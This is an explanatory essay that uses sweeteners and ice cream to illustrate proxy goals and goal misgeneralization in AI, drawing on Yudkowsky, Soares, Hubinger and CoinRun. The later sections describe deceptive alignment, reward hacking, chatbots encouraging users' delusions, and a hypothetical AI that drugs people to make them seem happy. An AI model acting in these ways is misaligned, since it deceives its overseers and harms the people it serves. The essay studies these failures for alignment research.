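# Sugar, ice cream and artificial sweeteners as an example of proxy goal misgeneralization

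## Why humans like sweetness, and how sweeteners separate it from energy

Natural selection gave people a taste for sweetness, which led their ancestors to energy-rich fruit and honey. The same taste now leads people to ice cream, and to diet drinks that contain almost no energy. Writers on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), including the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, often use this history to illustrate goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

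When an inherited trait helps animals leave more surviving young, natural selection makes the genes behind it more common in the next generation. Loosely, natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives, who carry many of the same genes. An animal does not need any idea of fitness to act in ways that increase it. A monkey eats a ripe fig because the fig tastes good, and it finds figs good because monkeys with that taste left more descendants. The good taste is a proxy, meaning something that an animal pursues (or a person measures) in place of another thing that usually accompanies it.

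Whether a proxy works depends on the surroundings. A species' ancestral environment is the set of conditions in which selection shaped its inherited traits. Human ancestors constantly needed calories, as the anthropologist Stephen Wooding explains in Sapiens' *Is a "Sweet Tooth" Genetic?*. Finding shelter and raising children both took energy, and people who were better at getting it had more children who survived. A forager who could taste sugar could judge a plant with one bite before working to gather and prepare it. Fruit was also fairly scarce, according to Scientific American's *Why Does Sugar Taste So Good?*, so a forager had little chance of eating too much sugar. That may be why people like even very high concentrations of it. Newborns already prefer sweeter formula, and in one experiment young children still liked a drink when it contained more sugar than could dissolve.

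### From the tongue to a habit

Sweet taste begins with a receptor on certain cells of the tongue and palate. The receptor works only when its two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3, are joined. When a sugar molecule binds to it, the cell sends a nerve signal through the brainstem to the taste areas of the cortex. The signal also reaches the reward circuitry, the brain systems that reinforce behaviour that led to certain sensations. Sweetness alone is enough to activate this circuitry. *Expectation Modulates Hedonic Experiences and Midbrain Responses to Sweet Flavor* (Mainetto, Westwater and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which both sugar and sweetener released dopamine, a chemical messenger central to reward, in animals whose food drained out before they could digest it.

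Dopamine neurons help animals learn which foods are sweet by responding to the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. When a fruit turns out sweeter than expected, its colour, its smell and the tree it hung on become more attractive the next time. People therefore inherit a liking for the sensation of sweetness and the machinery for learning what produces it, but they acquire the desire for ice cream in childhood by eating it.

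### Taste follows diet

Comparisons between species give firmer evidence about why humans like sweetness than stories about what helped early humans, which are easy to invent and hard to test. If a taste for sweetness exists because sugar was worth finding, animals that never eat sugar should tend to lose that taste.

Cats have lost the sweet receptor and ignore sugar, though they respond normally to bitter and sour tastes and to amino acids. *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2005) reports the sequences of both receptor genes in cats. The T1R3 gene looked intact, but the T1R2 gene lacked a stretch of 247 DNA letters and contained several premature stop signals. The team detected neither its RNA nor its protein in cat taste buds. Six more house cats, a tiger and a cheetah all had the same deletion. Dogs, which like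 sweet food, have a T1R2 gene much like the human one.

Li and colleagues could not tell whether the T1R2 gene broke before or after the ancestors of cats gave up plants. If it broke before, losing the ability to taste sweetness may have helped to push them towards meat. The link between eating meat and losing the gene is unlikely to be a coincidence, because several lineages of carnivores lost it independently, according to the review *A Matter of Taste*, although the ferret and the Canadian otter eat meat and still have an intact copy. All birds appear to lack the gene, yet hummingbirds live largely on nectar. *Functional Analyses of Bitter Taste Receptors in Domestic Cats (Felis catus)* describes how hummingbirds came to detect sugar with a receptor that originally responded to amino acids.

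German cockroaches eat nearly anything and prefer sweet food, so pest controllers mixed insecticide with glucose. Some populations evolved resistance to the poison. *Enormous expansion of the chemosensory gene repertoire in the omnivorous German cockroach* recounts that others evolved an aversion to glucose itself. In 2013, Wada-Katsumata, Silverman and Schal traced this aversion to the insects' taste hairs, where glucose now excites the neuron that normally responds to bitter substances. Glucose still held as much energy as before, but eating it had become dangerous, so selection turned the preference into an aversion. Diet soda puts no comparable selection pressure on people because it does not kill them before they have children.

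### One can of soda

A non-nutritive sweetener tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy in the amounts used. Sucralose, one of the most common, is ordinary sugar (sucrose) with chlorine in place of some of its oxygen-hydrogen groups. It binds to the same receptor on the tongue as sugar.

A standard can of soda contains about 39 grams of sugar. *Brain and physiological responses to flavored waters with different sweeteners* (Smeets, Veit and colleagues, 2026) lists 97 kilocalories for 25 grams of sucrose, so the sugar in the can provides about 151 kilocalories. Sucralose is usually said to be about 600 times as sweet as sugar by weight, though the true ratio varies with the concentration and the drink. At that ratio, 65 milligrams of sucralose would match the sweetness of the 39 grams of sugar. Even if the body could burn sucralose as completely as sugar, 65 milligrams would yield about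 a quarter of a kilocalorie. The sucralose would therefore provide the same sweetness with at most 1/600 of the energy.

Ice cream is a different kind of failure from diet soda, though discussions of the example often conflate them. Sweetness was a proxy for energy, and energy was a proxy for survival and reproduction. Diet soda breaks the link between sweetness and energy. Ice cream is sweet and does contain a lot of energy, but more energy no longer benefits a well-fed person. According to *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference* (Tan, Sisti and colleagues, 2020), the average American ate less than 10 pounds of sugar a year in the 1800s and now eats more than 100. Ice cream also appeals to people because of its fat. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* shows that, in mice, fat creates its own preferences through nerves that run from the gut to the brain.

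### A second sensor in the gut

Mice respond to more than sweetness when choosing between sugar and sweetener. Tan and colleagues offered them a bottle of glucose solution and a bottle of the sweetener acesulfame K, at strengths the mice found about equally attractive. The mice drank from both at first, but by 48 hours they were drinking almost entirely from the sugar bottle.

Taste cannot explain the switch, because mice that cannot taste sweetness make it too. de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008), in *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, had already found that such mice come to prefer sucrose, and that drinking it releases dopamine in their ventral striatum, a part of the reward circuitry that also responds to pleasant tastes. Tan's group traced the signal from the intestine up the vagus nerve to a cluster of neurons in the brainstem. When they silenced those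 neurons, the mice still chose sweet drinks over water but never learned to prefer sugar to sweetener. They also created a preference artificially by making the neurons respond to a drug and adding the drug to a flavour the mice disliked. That flavour's share of the drinking rose from 18% to 61%.

Researchers dispute the details of the nerve pathway. The review *Learning of food preferences* describes several older experiments in which rats and mice still learned to prefer glucose-paired flavours after the vagus nerve was cut below the diaphragm. *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* reports that the nerve responds to sweeteners in the gut as well as to sugars, so the contrast between them is less clear-cut than Tan's recordings suggest. The evidence for the behaviour itself is stronger. *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties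 of food* (Beeler, McCutcheon and Cao, 2012) reports that sweet taste alone makes animals drink more, but loses much of its power to reinforce behaviour without nutrition.

Two of Tan's tests suggest that the gut does not measure energy directly, although de Araujo's group attributed their result to calories. Mice developed a strong preference for a modified glucose that the body cannot use as fuel, but none for fructose, which the body can use. The sensor appears to be SGLT-1, a transport protein that carries glucose and its close chemical relatives across the gut wall, and it responds to the shape of the molecule. So the gut also relies on a proxy, though a better one than taste, since glucose in the intestine nearly always means energy in ordinary food. Chemists can still make molecules that trigger the sensor without providing energy.

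### Trials in people

Most of this work was done in rodents. According to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), Charles Zuker, who led Tan's group, believes humans have essentially the same glucose-sensing pathway. That is plausible, but researchers can't do experiments of this kind in people and have to rely on brain scans and questionnaires.

The largest recent trial of this sort is *Non-caloric sweetener effects on brain appetite regulation* (Chakravartti, Jann and colleagues, 2025). On separate mornings, after fasting overnight, 75 adults aged 18 to 35 drank 300 millilitres of water, of a sucralose drink, or of a drink with 75 grams of sugar, the amount in nearly two cans of soda. The team matched the two sweet drinks for sweetness, and each participant tried the drinks in random order. Scans measured blood flow in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps regulate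 appetite. Blood flow in its lateral part was higher after sucralose than after either sugar or water. Hunger ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, were 0.575 points higher after sucralose than after sugar.

Hunger after sucralose did not differ from hunger after water. Headlines about sweeteners making people hungry tend to rest on the comparison with sugar, but the comparison with water deserves equal weight. The sugar drink reduced people's appetite, and it contained about 290 kilocalories, while the sucralose drink contained none. The extra blood flow is harder to interpret, since it came with no extra hunger relative to water. The trial tested only one sweetener, in single doses and without food.

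In a newer trial, Smeets and colleagues gave 30 adults of healthy weight six drinks on six days, including water, a sucralose drink and one with 25 grams of sugar, and found no difference in hypothalamic blood flow. The smaller dose of sugar may explain why the earlier effect did not appear. Hunger ratings were about 7 points lower on a 100-point scale after sugar than after water, and about 5 points lower after sucralose. The five-point difference is hard to interpret because the water had no flavour and participants could recognise it. One author works for Tate & Lyle, the sweetener manufacturer that made the drinks.

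What people eat after a sweetened drink matters more than what they report. In *Acute and Prolonged Effects of Sweeteners and Sweetness Enhancers*, Andersen, Kjølbæk and colleagues (2026) gave adults either water or a drink as sweet as 50 grams of sugar, then let them eat pizza until they were comfortably full. The two groups ate similar amounts, though with only 26 participants the trial could have missed a modest difference. Sweeteners did not drive people to overeat in longer trials either. *Effects of Non-Nutritive Sweeteners and Sweet Taste Exposure on Weight Management* (Čad, Appleton and colleagues, 2026) reviews three European projects. In one, people who had lost weight and then included sweeteners in their diet were 7.2 kilograms below their starting weight after a year, compared with 5.6 kilograms for people who avoided them. In another, six months on a very sweet diet did not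 change how much people liked sweetness. The review covers only these projects, and one author works for the food company Cargill. The World Health Organization gives more weight to observational studies and advises against using sweeteners for weight control.

Satiety limits the harm from both diet soda and ice cream. Diet soda gives the pleasure of sugar without making the body respond as if it had received 150 kilocalories, so the drinker still gets hungry and eats something else. Fullness does eventually stop people eating ice cream, but its effect is weak because sugar in the gut also stimulates appetite and makes people like the accompanying flavour more, as *How the Sea Salt Chocolate Cookie Became a Thing* explains.

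People may learn that sweeteners provide less energy than sugar. Mainetto and colleagues scanned the brains of 27 volunteers who could not reliably tell sugared lemonade from diet lemonade. The volunteers found the diet lemonade more pleasant when they wrongly expected sugar, and their midbrain, which contains many dopamine neurons, responded to it more strongly. The researchers suspect that years of drinking both kinds had taught the volunteers to value sugar more.

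The idea that sweetness is a proxy for calories explains well why the taste exists, but only partly explains what people now eat. Sweetness is one of several signals, and the slower ones partly correct it. These slower signals can fail too. Sucralose does not activate the gut's sugar circuit, but Tan and colleagues propose a new class of sweeteners that would act on both that circuit and the tongue, in the hope of weakening the drive to eat sugar.

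## What Yudkowsky and Soares use the example to show

Yudkowsky has argued from human appetites since 2007, and he and Nate Soares make the same argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Yudkowsky and Soares draw two claims from the history of sweet food. The first, divergence, is that a creature can end up wanting something other than what natural selection favoured in its ancestors. The second, unpredictability, is that an observer who knew what selection favoured still could not have predicted which food the creature would choose.

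Neither divergence nor unpredictability implies the other. A species could drift from its ancestral diet in a way anyone could have foreseen, or settle on a very odd food that nourishes it well. Diet soda is good evidence of divergence, while ice cream is mostly evidence of unpredictability. Some of the confusion about the example comes from using one food to prove both claims.

### Why people do not simply want descendants

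In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky tries to explain why selection for inclusive genetic fitness never produced an animal that wants inclusive genetic fitness. Such an animal is possible in principle. It would eat because it believed that it needed food to have children, which answers the occasional objection that an animal without hunger would starve. It would give up sweets once they stopped helping it have children, and it would have no interest in sex with contraception.

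Part of Yudkowsky's explanation is that fitness is hard to think about, so an early human who tried to maximise it by reasoning would have done badly. Relatedness depends on shared genetic variation within a breeding population, so a person's sister counts as one-half related, even though a chimpanzee shares about 95% of that person's genes. Biologists have understood the full range of causes of reproductive success for at most a century.

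Inborn knowledge could have solved that problem, but rewards evolved long before reasoning did. An animal that eats sugary food in autumn can store fat, live through the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. Animals without human foresight cannot reason through those steps, but an apple tastes good at once, so they only have to learn how to get more apples.

When human ancestors began to reason about distant consequences, they reasoned about how to get what they already liked. Natural selection had a single criterion, but it had produced many separate desires, which Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire". Adding the ability to plan took a far smaller genetic change than replacing all these desires with a desire for descendants would have, and selection cannot redesign a brain the way a programmer can rewrite code. So people became clever about obtaining sugar and sex, and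 eventually invented cookies and condoms.

Nobody can rerun history to test this story. The part about sweetness has independent support from the carnivores that lost the taste. The part about planning is plausible but rests mainly on the observation that people use contraception. If the story is right, it explains divergence directly. It also gives a reason to expect surprises, because to predict what people will do, an observer would have to know how dozens of separate appetites trade off in surroundings where none of them evolved.

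Yudkowsky thinks it is good that people love music and novelty and don't want to fill the galaxy with copies of their genes. In his analogy to AI, however, humans take the place of natural selection, and the AI has the unexpected tastes.

### Ice cream as a superstimulus

In February 2023 a host of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless asked Yudkowsky why it was so difficult to align an AI with even basic morality. He gave the example of natural selection, which had optimised for one simple criterion over millions of generations and produced creatures with no idea what the criterion was. If people wanted what selection favoured, he said, they would find condoms revolting and men would fight for the chance to donate to sperm banks. Contraception shows the gap between what people want and what selection favoured more directly than any food does, because it separates a pleasure from reproduction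 itself, whereas sucralose only separates a pleasure from energy.

Yudkowsky brought up ice cream later, when the hosts asked what an AI might want. He said that people evolved to want strawberries, honey and cooked gazelle, but that ice cream combined more sugar, salt and fat than anything in the ancestral environment and suited their taste buds better than anything that had existed before. By analogy, a system trained very hard to predict humans might come to like tiny artificial things that met its definition of "human" and were easier to predict than real people. He called this a wild guess.

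In this account, ice cream is a superstimulus, something artificial that triggers an evolved response more strongly than anything natural did. It is a poor example of unpredictability, because anyone who knew that people liked sugar, fat and salt could have guessed that they would make foods with more of all three once they were able to.

The telling was also factually wrong, as a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out. Honey and animal fat existed in the ancestral environment, and people could combine them into something much richer than ice cream. The table gives the commenter's figures, along with calculated salt and energy values for the mixtures. The calculations assume that honey contains no salt and that sugar has 4 kilocalories per gram and fat has 9.

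| Food | Sugar | Fat | Salt | Energy from sugar and fat, per 100 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ice cream | 20% | 10% | 0.08% | 170 kcal |
| Equal parts honey and animal fat | 41% | 50% | 0.08% | 614 kcal |
| 30% honey, 70% animal fat | 25% | 70% | 0.11% | 728 kcal |

Equal parts of honey and fat contain no more salt than ice cream does, so the commenter also suggested the fattier mixture, which has more sugar, fat and salt than ice cream. Neither cost nor technique has prevented ice cream makers from using more sugar and fat. The commenter cited an experiment in which the best-liked recipe had about 15% sugar and 15% fat, far from the proportions in the honey and fat mixtures.

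Yudkowsky replied "Point conceded" and then restated the argument. Selection favoured a taste for high-calorie food, but people ended up preferring ice cream, which did not exist in the ancestral environment and lacks the micronutrients that usually came with ancestral food. Ice cream resembles scarce and valuable foods in some ways, but its appeal also depends on being cold, which matches nothing obvious about how early humans ate. Hardly anyone could have predicted this by simple means. He thought the correction made the analogy more meaningful but harder to explain to a general audience. As an example for the old version of the argument, he proposed internet pornography, since flat images of people were also absent from the ancestral environment, and he hoped somebody would find a more presentable substitute.

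The concession changed the argument more than Yudkowsky's reply suggests. Ice cream had been an example of people overshooting in a direction an observer could have foreseen. It became an example of people stopping well short of the richest food available and choosing on grounds an observer would have missed. This makes it a better argument for unpredictability but no better an argument for divergence, since ice cream still contains plenty of energy.

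Other commenters speculated that, because melted ice cream and warm cola taste too sweet to many people, chilling them may get past a natural aversion to excessive sweetness while the sugar still reaches the blood. This explanation does not fit well with the young children who still liked a drink containing more sugar than could dissolve.

### Sucralose and the problem of a good record

The book makes its point more clearly with sucralose. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that natural selection made people enjoy the taste of sugar but not desire energy itself, so once they had enough control over their surroundings, they made a substance that supplied only the taste.

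A person who drinks diet soda usually knows that it contains almost no energy and often chooses it for that reason. This is a very clear case of someone pursuing a proxy after it has lost its connection with the original target. The divergence is limited, though, because the drinker still gets hungry and eats other food, and avoiding sugar may not harm a well-fed person's survival or reproduction. Sucralose shows that people will pursue sweetness without the energy that selection favoured as a means to fitness, but evidence that they have diverged from fitness itself has to come from contraception or falling birth rates.

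Yudkowsky and Soares apply this point to AI, arguing that developers cannot directly give a system a desire to help people, so they train it on outward signs of helpfulness, such as users' approval of its answers. A system with more power than it had in training might then drug people to make them express happiness. Or it might have acquired a stranger preference, best satisfied by something "as different from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar", in the words of AI Frontiers.

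The book also mentions the peacock's tail, which makes the bird easier for predators to see and catch. Like ice cream, the tail is an example of unpredictability. It is a surprising product of selection but not a departure from fitness, because peahens prefer males with showy tails, so the tail helps a male reproduce even while it shortens his life.

Soares added an argument about evidence in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). The host, Spencer Greenberg, objected that AI models had become much better behaved between GPT-3 and GPT-5, which ought to be encouraging. Soares asked him to imagine watching early humans with two theories in mind: that they care about reproducing, or that they care about various things that happen to lead to reproduction and will invent birth control when they can. Both theories predict that the humans will have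 more children as they get cleverer, so an observer who sees this happen can't use it to decide which theory is true.

Evidence shifts the odds between two theories only if it is more likely under one than under the other, so an observer has to look for behaviour on which their predictions differ. Soares suggests that people's gorging on honeycomb might have hinted at a sweet tooth. He sees a similar hint in chatbots that encourage a user's delusions. When asked in the abstract, they answer that a person with symptoms of psychosis should get some sleep, but they don't act accordingly in real conversations.

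Soares is right that a good record under familiar conditions is weak evidence here. He is less convincing when he says that the deviations stay hidden until a creature is clever enough to make new options for itself, because an observer can make those options too. Researchers routinely give mice sweeteners, and someone could have run the same test on a forager with sucralose. The harder part would have been suspecting sweetness in the first place, and Soares does say that an observer needs to know what to look for.

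### The aliens and the bear fat

The book illustrates unpredictability with imaginary aliens who have studied human evolution closely. Signore Galilei's blog post *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025) describes the passage, which is in the fourth chapter. The aliens know that human taste buds respond to fat and sugar because these supply usable energy, and they may also realise that people crave salt. They therefore predict that humans will love raw bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes, but the food in supermarket freezers turns out to be ice cream.

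This is the objection from the Effective Altruism Forum, reused to support the argument. A commenter who says they were partly responsible for the honeyed fat example could not remember who chose bear fat, but thought it might have been Yudkowsky.

The blogger Signore Galilei noticed that the passage assumes, without testing it, that people would not much like the aliens' dish. Galilei bought a jar of bear fat, rendered rather than raw because of the risk of parasites, and served it with good honey and salt flakes at Inkhaven, a gathering of bloggers. About ten people tried it and six filled in a survey. Three rated ice cream higher, two rated the bear fat higher and one gave both a 10. Both averaged 8.5 out of 10.

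Six answers are too few to establish which food people prefer, and these came from people who had volunteered to eat bear fat at an event where the joke was well known. Signore Galilei also notes that the tasters were comparing a novel, carefully presented snack with their memory of whatever ice cream came to mind. The blogger ate an ice cream sandwich an hour later and thought it was perhaps worse than the bear fat, though ice cream from a local shop was much better. Still, the result shows that the aliens' guess was reasonable.

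Yudkowsky suspected that some of his admirers were determined to prove him wrong. He asked why nobody was trying to get rich by selling the bear fat if a third of tasters really preferred it. Signore Galilei replied that nobody could get a steady supply of autumn bear fat. Yudkowsky suggested beef tallow instead, and the blogger thought that honeyed tallow might do better than most new packaged foods on taste alone but would need extraordinary marketing.

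Signore Galilei concluded that the aliens could predict what people would enjoy but not what they would mass-produce. This reading defends the passage but weakens the analogy with AI, as another commenter noticed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a weak AI may behave as its makers expect because its circumstances leave it little choice, and that it will turn to something strange when it becomes powerful enough to do as it likes. If people prefer honeyed bear fat and eat ice cream only because bears are hard to farm, then they eat the surprising food because their choices are limited, and with more power they would move towards the food that the aliens predicted. The same commenter thought that the wider argument survived, because people who could design any food they wanted, and alter their own taste buds, would move on from bear fat to something else. That may be so, but the argument then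 relies on a forecast instead of an example that anyone can check.

### Could the aliens have done better?

Several commenters thought ice cream was fairly easy to predict from how people get their food. Bears are dangerous, breed slowly and do not live in herds. They also eat some meat, so it takes more plants to feed them, since each step from plant to herbivore to carnivore loses roughly nine-tenths of the energy. A farmer does better to keep grazing animals, and to milk them rather than kill them. Sugar from plants is also easier to produce in bulk than honey.

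A large helping of pure fat also makes many people feel sick, whereas cream consists of small droplets of fat in water and disperses easily in the stomach. One commenter, however, reported sipping 150 millilitres of olive oil over 45 minutes without trouble. Raw meat and fat can carry parasites, so people have good reason to find them disgusting. By this reasoning, aliens who had thought about the problem for five minutes would have predicted sweetened cream instead of bear fat.

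The obvious reply is that everyone making this argument already knew the answer. One commenter asked whether the critics could predict some other product of evolution equally well without already knowing about it, and nobody in the exchange offered such a prediction. Another listed what the aliens would need to know to predict chocolate ice cream in particular: the chemistry of life on Earth, the habits of its animals, how mammals feed their young, and enough about insect and human nerves to guess that plants would make something like caffeine and that people would enjoy it.

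The main critic answered that the aliens had no reason to limit themselves in this way. If they had seen people turn wolves into dogs, they would know about domestication, and they could feed a few humans a bowl of fat and watch what happened. They would not have to predict ice cream from the savannah, either. Thousands of years passed between the first livestock and the first ice cream, so they would have had plenty of time to notice how human tastes were changing. This approach makes sense for people, who changed slowly, but it would help less with the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, an AI that gained new abilities quickly or resisted correction once it had them.

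Both sides are partly right because they have different predictions in mind. It seems a careful observer could predict "something sweet and fatty from a domesticated animal", but probably not "frozen", and milkshakes show that it doesn't have to be frozen solid. Yudkowsky and Soares need unpredictability in their argument because developers who could foresee how a system's wants would diverge could adjust the training to compensate. The finer details hardly matter for that purpose. Aliens who expected bear fat were wrong about the specific food but right that people would seek out sugar, fat and salt, and a developer who understood an AI that well would know a good deal about what to guard against.

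Sucralose would have been harder for the aliens to predict, though how hard depends on what they knew. If they knew only that selection favoured people who obtained energy, they would have expected people to seek energy, and a factory making sweet powder with no usable energy would have baffled them. If they knew that the reward came from a receptor on the tongue, they could have expected such a powder once humans learned enough chemistry. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are closer to the aliens who knew only about selection. Developers know what they reward in training, but Soares says they do not understand what the training shapes inside the system.

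## The example in the theory of inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced most of the terms for the gap between what training rewards and what it produces. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible actions or designs for those that score best on a goal represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching for a good shape.

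A training algorithm is an optimizer too. It searches through the possible settings of a neural network for those that score well on some criterion, called the base objective. If the trained network also searches, for instance by comparing plans, it has a goal of its own, called the mesa-objective (from the Greek for "below"). Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the developers want.

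Hubinger and colleagues illustrate these terms with human evolution. Natural selection is the training process, its base objective is roughly inclusive genetic fitness, and the human brain is the optimizer it produced. Plants only follow rules that selection has tuned, but people make plans, so they can do things that never happened during their evolution, such as building computers, and can decide not to have children. The paper doesn't mention sugar or ice cream. Its examples of human proxies are food, resources, community, mating and avoiding pain.

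In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say they do not expect the comparison to hold up under intense scrutiny, but offer it as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". If selection for fitness produced a planner that wants something else, that single case proves such a result is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

The definition also limits which part of the sweetener story counts, because a mouse that drinks sweetened water out of habit may not be searching for anything, while people who develop diet drinks clearly are.

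### How training acts on a goal

Two lines summarise the relation between the objectives:

```
θ* = arg max over θ of E[ O_base(π_θ) ]
π_θ = arg max over π of E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]
```

Here θ stands for the network's settings, π for a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) and E for an average over situations. In the lower line, a system with given settings follows the policy that scores best on its own mesa-objective. In the upper line, training picks the settings whose policy scores best on the base objective. The mesa-objective does not appear in the upper line, so training can affect it only through the behaviour it produces.

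In the food example, θ would be a genome. One forager might eat figs because they are sweet, and another because she wants children. As long as everything sweet is nourishing, they eat the same figs and leave the same number of descendants, so selection does not favour either motive.

Hubinger and colleagues call a system pseudo-aligned if its goal agrees with the base objective on the training data but not everywhere else. An agent trained in mazes where all the doors are red may have learned to find doors or to find red things, and an observer can't tell which from its behaviour until it is put in a maze where the doors are blue.

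In a less obvious example, a lamp always lights up ten seconds after an agent presses a button. The agent gets its reward when the lamp comes on, so the delay shows that the reward is for the light rather than the button press, but an agent that likes pressing buttons still behaves exactly like one that likes light. Sugar has a similar delay, since the taste comes at once and the energy later. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, when several goals fit the training equally well, the outcome also depends on how likely each goal was to arise in the first place.

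### Why training may favour proxies

One reason selection produced proxy goals is that they save computation. A person who cared only about spreading genes would have to work out that eating, cooperating and avoiding injury all helped. Such a child would avoid stubbing a toe only after realising that the injury slightly reduced the child's chances of reproducing twenty years later. Because selection made food pleasant and injury painful, the brain can skip this reasoning and plan how to get food.

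Proxies can also take less information to specify. Early humans could not have inferred that DNA exists from anything they saw or heard, so a desire to spread genes would have required an inborn model of DNA and of everything that affects fitness. The genome, which specifies the brain only indirectly, would have had to encode all of it. A liking for sweetness takes much less information, because a receptor on the tongue already responds to sugar.

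Hubinger and colleagues note that machine learning seems to differ from evolution on this second point. Training sets a network's parameters directly, and the network's input may contain plenty of information about the base objective. A language model's training text includes long discussions of what developers want from AI, whereas early humans had no way to learn about genetic fitness. The argument from brevity is therefore weaker for language models, though the argument from computation still applies.

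A system can learn what the base objective is without adopting it. In the extreme case, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, the system scores well in training only so that training will not change its goal.

### A causal graph for sweetness

A system is proxy aligned if it does well in training because it pursues a proxy for the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues use a causal graph to explain that, in training, something the system can do must raise both the mesa-objective and the base objective. Their example is a cleaning robot whose mesa-objective is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner. Vacuuming collects dust and cleans the floor, so the robot does well until it learns that it can get more dust from the soil of a potted plant.

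They do not draw the graph for sweetness, but it is easy to do:

```
Ancestral diet:  sweet taste <-- eating sugary food --> energy --> fitness
Diet soda:       sweet taste <-- drinking sucralose
Ice cream:       sweet taste <-- eating ice cream   --> energy
```

In the ancestral environment, sugary food tasted sweet and increased fitness. Sucralose tastes sweet but doesn't increase fitness, so it corresponds to the potted plant. With ice cream, only the last arrow, from energy to fitness, is missing. The graph leaves out the slower reward from the glucose sensor in the gut.

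### Goal misgeneralization and CoinRun

It is hard to check whether a neural network contains a mesa-optimizer, partly because there is no precise general definition of an optimizer. The idea of goal misgeneralization avoids this difficulty because it describes how a trained system behaves in new situations, whatever goes on inside it. Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the developers have specified the goal correctly, as the full title of *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) states.

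The classic demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on the game by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level but often missed the coin.

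A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), trained a standard agent in the same way on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, so lack of practice does not explain the result. The coin was on the right in every level, so the agent could not learn from practice whether the goal was to get the coin or to go right.

The more often the researchers placed the coin at random during training, the less often the agent ran past it. In the replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization*, scattering coins over just the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find them anywhere. The 2023 follow-up describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin by continuing to train on the altered levels, without receiving any reward information there.

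### Does diet soda fit the definition?

The CoinRun agent gets no points when it runs past the coin, but a person drinking diet soda still gets the sweet taste. Whether drinking diet soda is goal misgeneralization depends on which process counts as the training. It could be natural selection, which shaped human reward circuitry over many generations, or the learning through which that circuitry shapes each person's habits over a lifetime.

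The reading closest to CoinRun treats natural selection as the training process and people's reward circuitry as part of the trained system. Selection produced an imperfect reward, tied to sweetness instead of fitness. People remain competent in a world of supermarkets, but they pursue something that correlated with fitness only in the ancestral environment.

In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023), Soares objects to the term "misgeneralization" even in the evolutionary case. He writes that a primate that invents condoms is not extending its concept of genetic fitness in the wrong direction, because "it didn't even really have that concept to misgeneralize". Some commenters replied that the "mis" refers to what the programmer intended, as when a programmer says that her software did the wrong thing. Another suggested "malgeneralization", which does not imply that there was one correct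 way to generalize. Soares is right about the primate's psychology, but the usual definition doesn't require the system ever to have had the intended goal.

Another comment in the same discussion poses more of a problem for the food example. The commenter holds that goal misgeneralization occurs only if the system does badly at the training objective, and diet soda, unlike contraception, may not reduce a well-fed person's reproductive fitness.

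The answer changes if the training is a lifetime of learning. The reward is then the sweet taste, and someone who likes diet soda has learned to want what the reward circuitry reinforces. The fault lies in the reward rather than in how the goal generalized, as when a developer writes a scoring rule that leaves out something important. Drinking diet soda then looks like reward hacking, which *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) defines as taking actions that the designers did not intend but that lead to high reward. Meinke's example is a boat in a video game that spun in circles collecting points.

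| Behaviour | Training process | What it favours | Does the behaviour still achieve this? | Closest term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs past the coin | Reinforcement learning | Reaching the coin | No | Goal misgeneralization |
| Boat spins in circles | Reinforcement learning | Points | Yes | Reward hacking |
| Person uses contraception | Natural selection | Fitness | No | Goal misgeneralization |
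| Person drinks diet soda | Natural selection | Fitness | No, but it may cost nothing | Borderline goal misgeneralization |
| Person drinks diet soda | Learning over a lifetime | Sweet taste, then glucose in the gut | Partly | Reward hacking |

A nutritionist can know that the taste for sweetness evolved because her ancestors needed sugar, and still enjoy a diet soda. Her knowledge doesn't change any row of the table, but it rules out ignorance as the explanation for her choice. She isn't making a mistake, because she isn't pursuing reproductive fitness.

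Soares worries mainly about this difference between knowing and caring. He describes two AIs that both seem to make people happy during training. One has a slightly wrong concept of happiness and, once it is powerful, locks people in cells and pumps them full of opiates. The other has a mixture of unrelated desires that happened to combine to produce helpful behaviour, and it later spends its resources on satisfying those desires. He considers primates with junk food and condoms closer to the second AI. Several readers doubted that the two cases really differed, since both AIs ended up with the wrong goal.

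Soares says the hard part of preventing such failures is getting an AI to pursue what its makers meant, even once it understands them. People often dismiss the problem by assuming that a smarter AI would understand. He agrees that it would, and GPT-4 could already explain why drugging isolated people should not count as making them happy.

### Models that follow the grader

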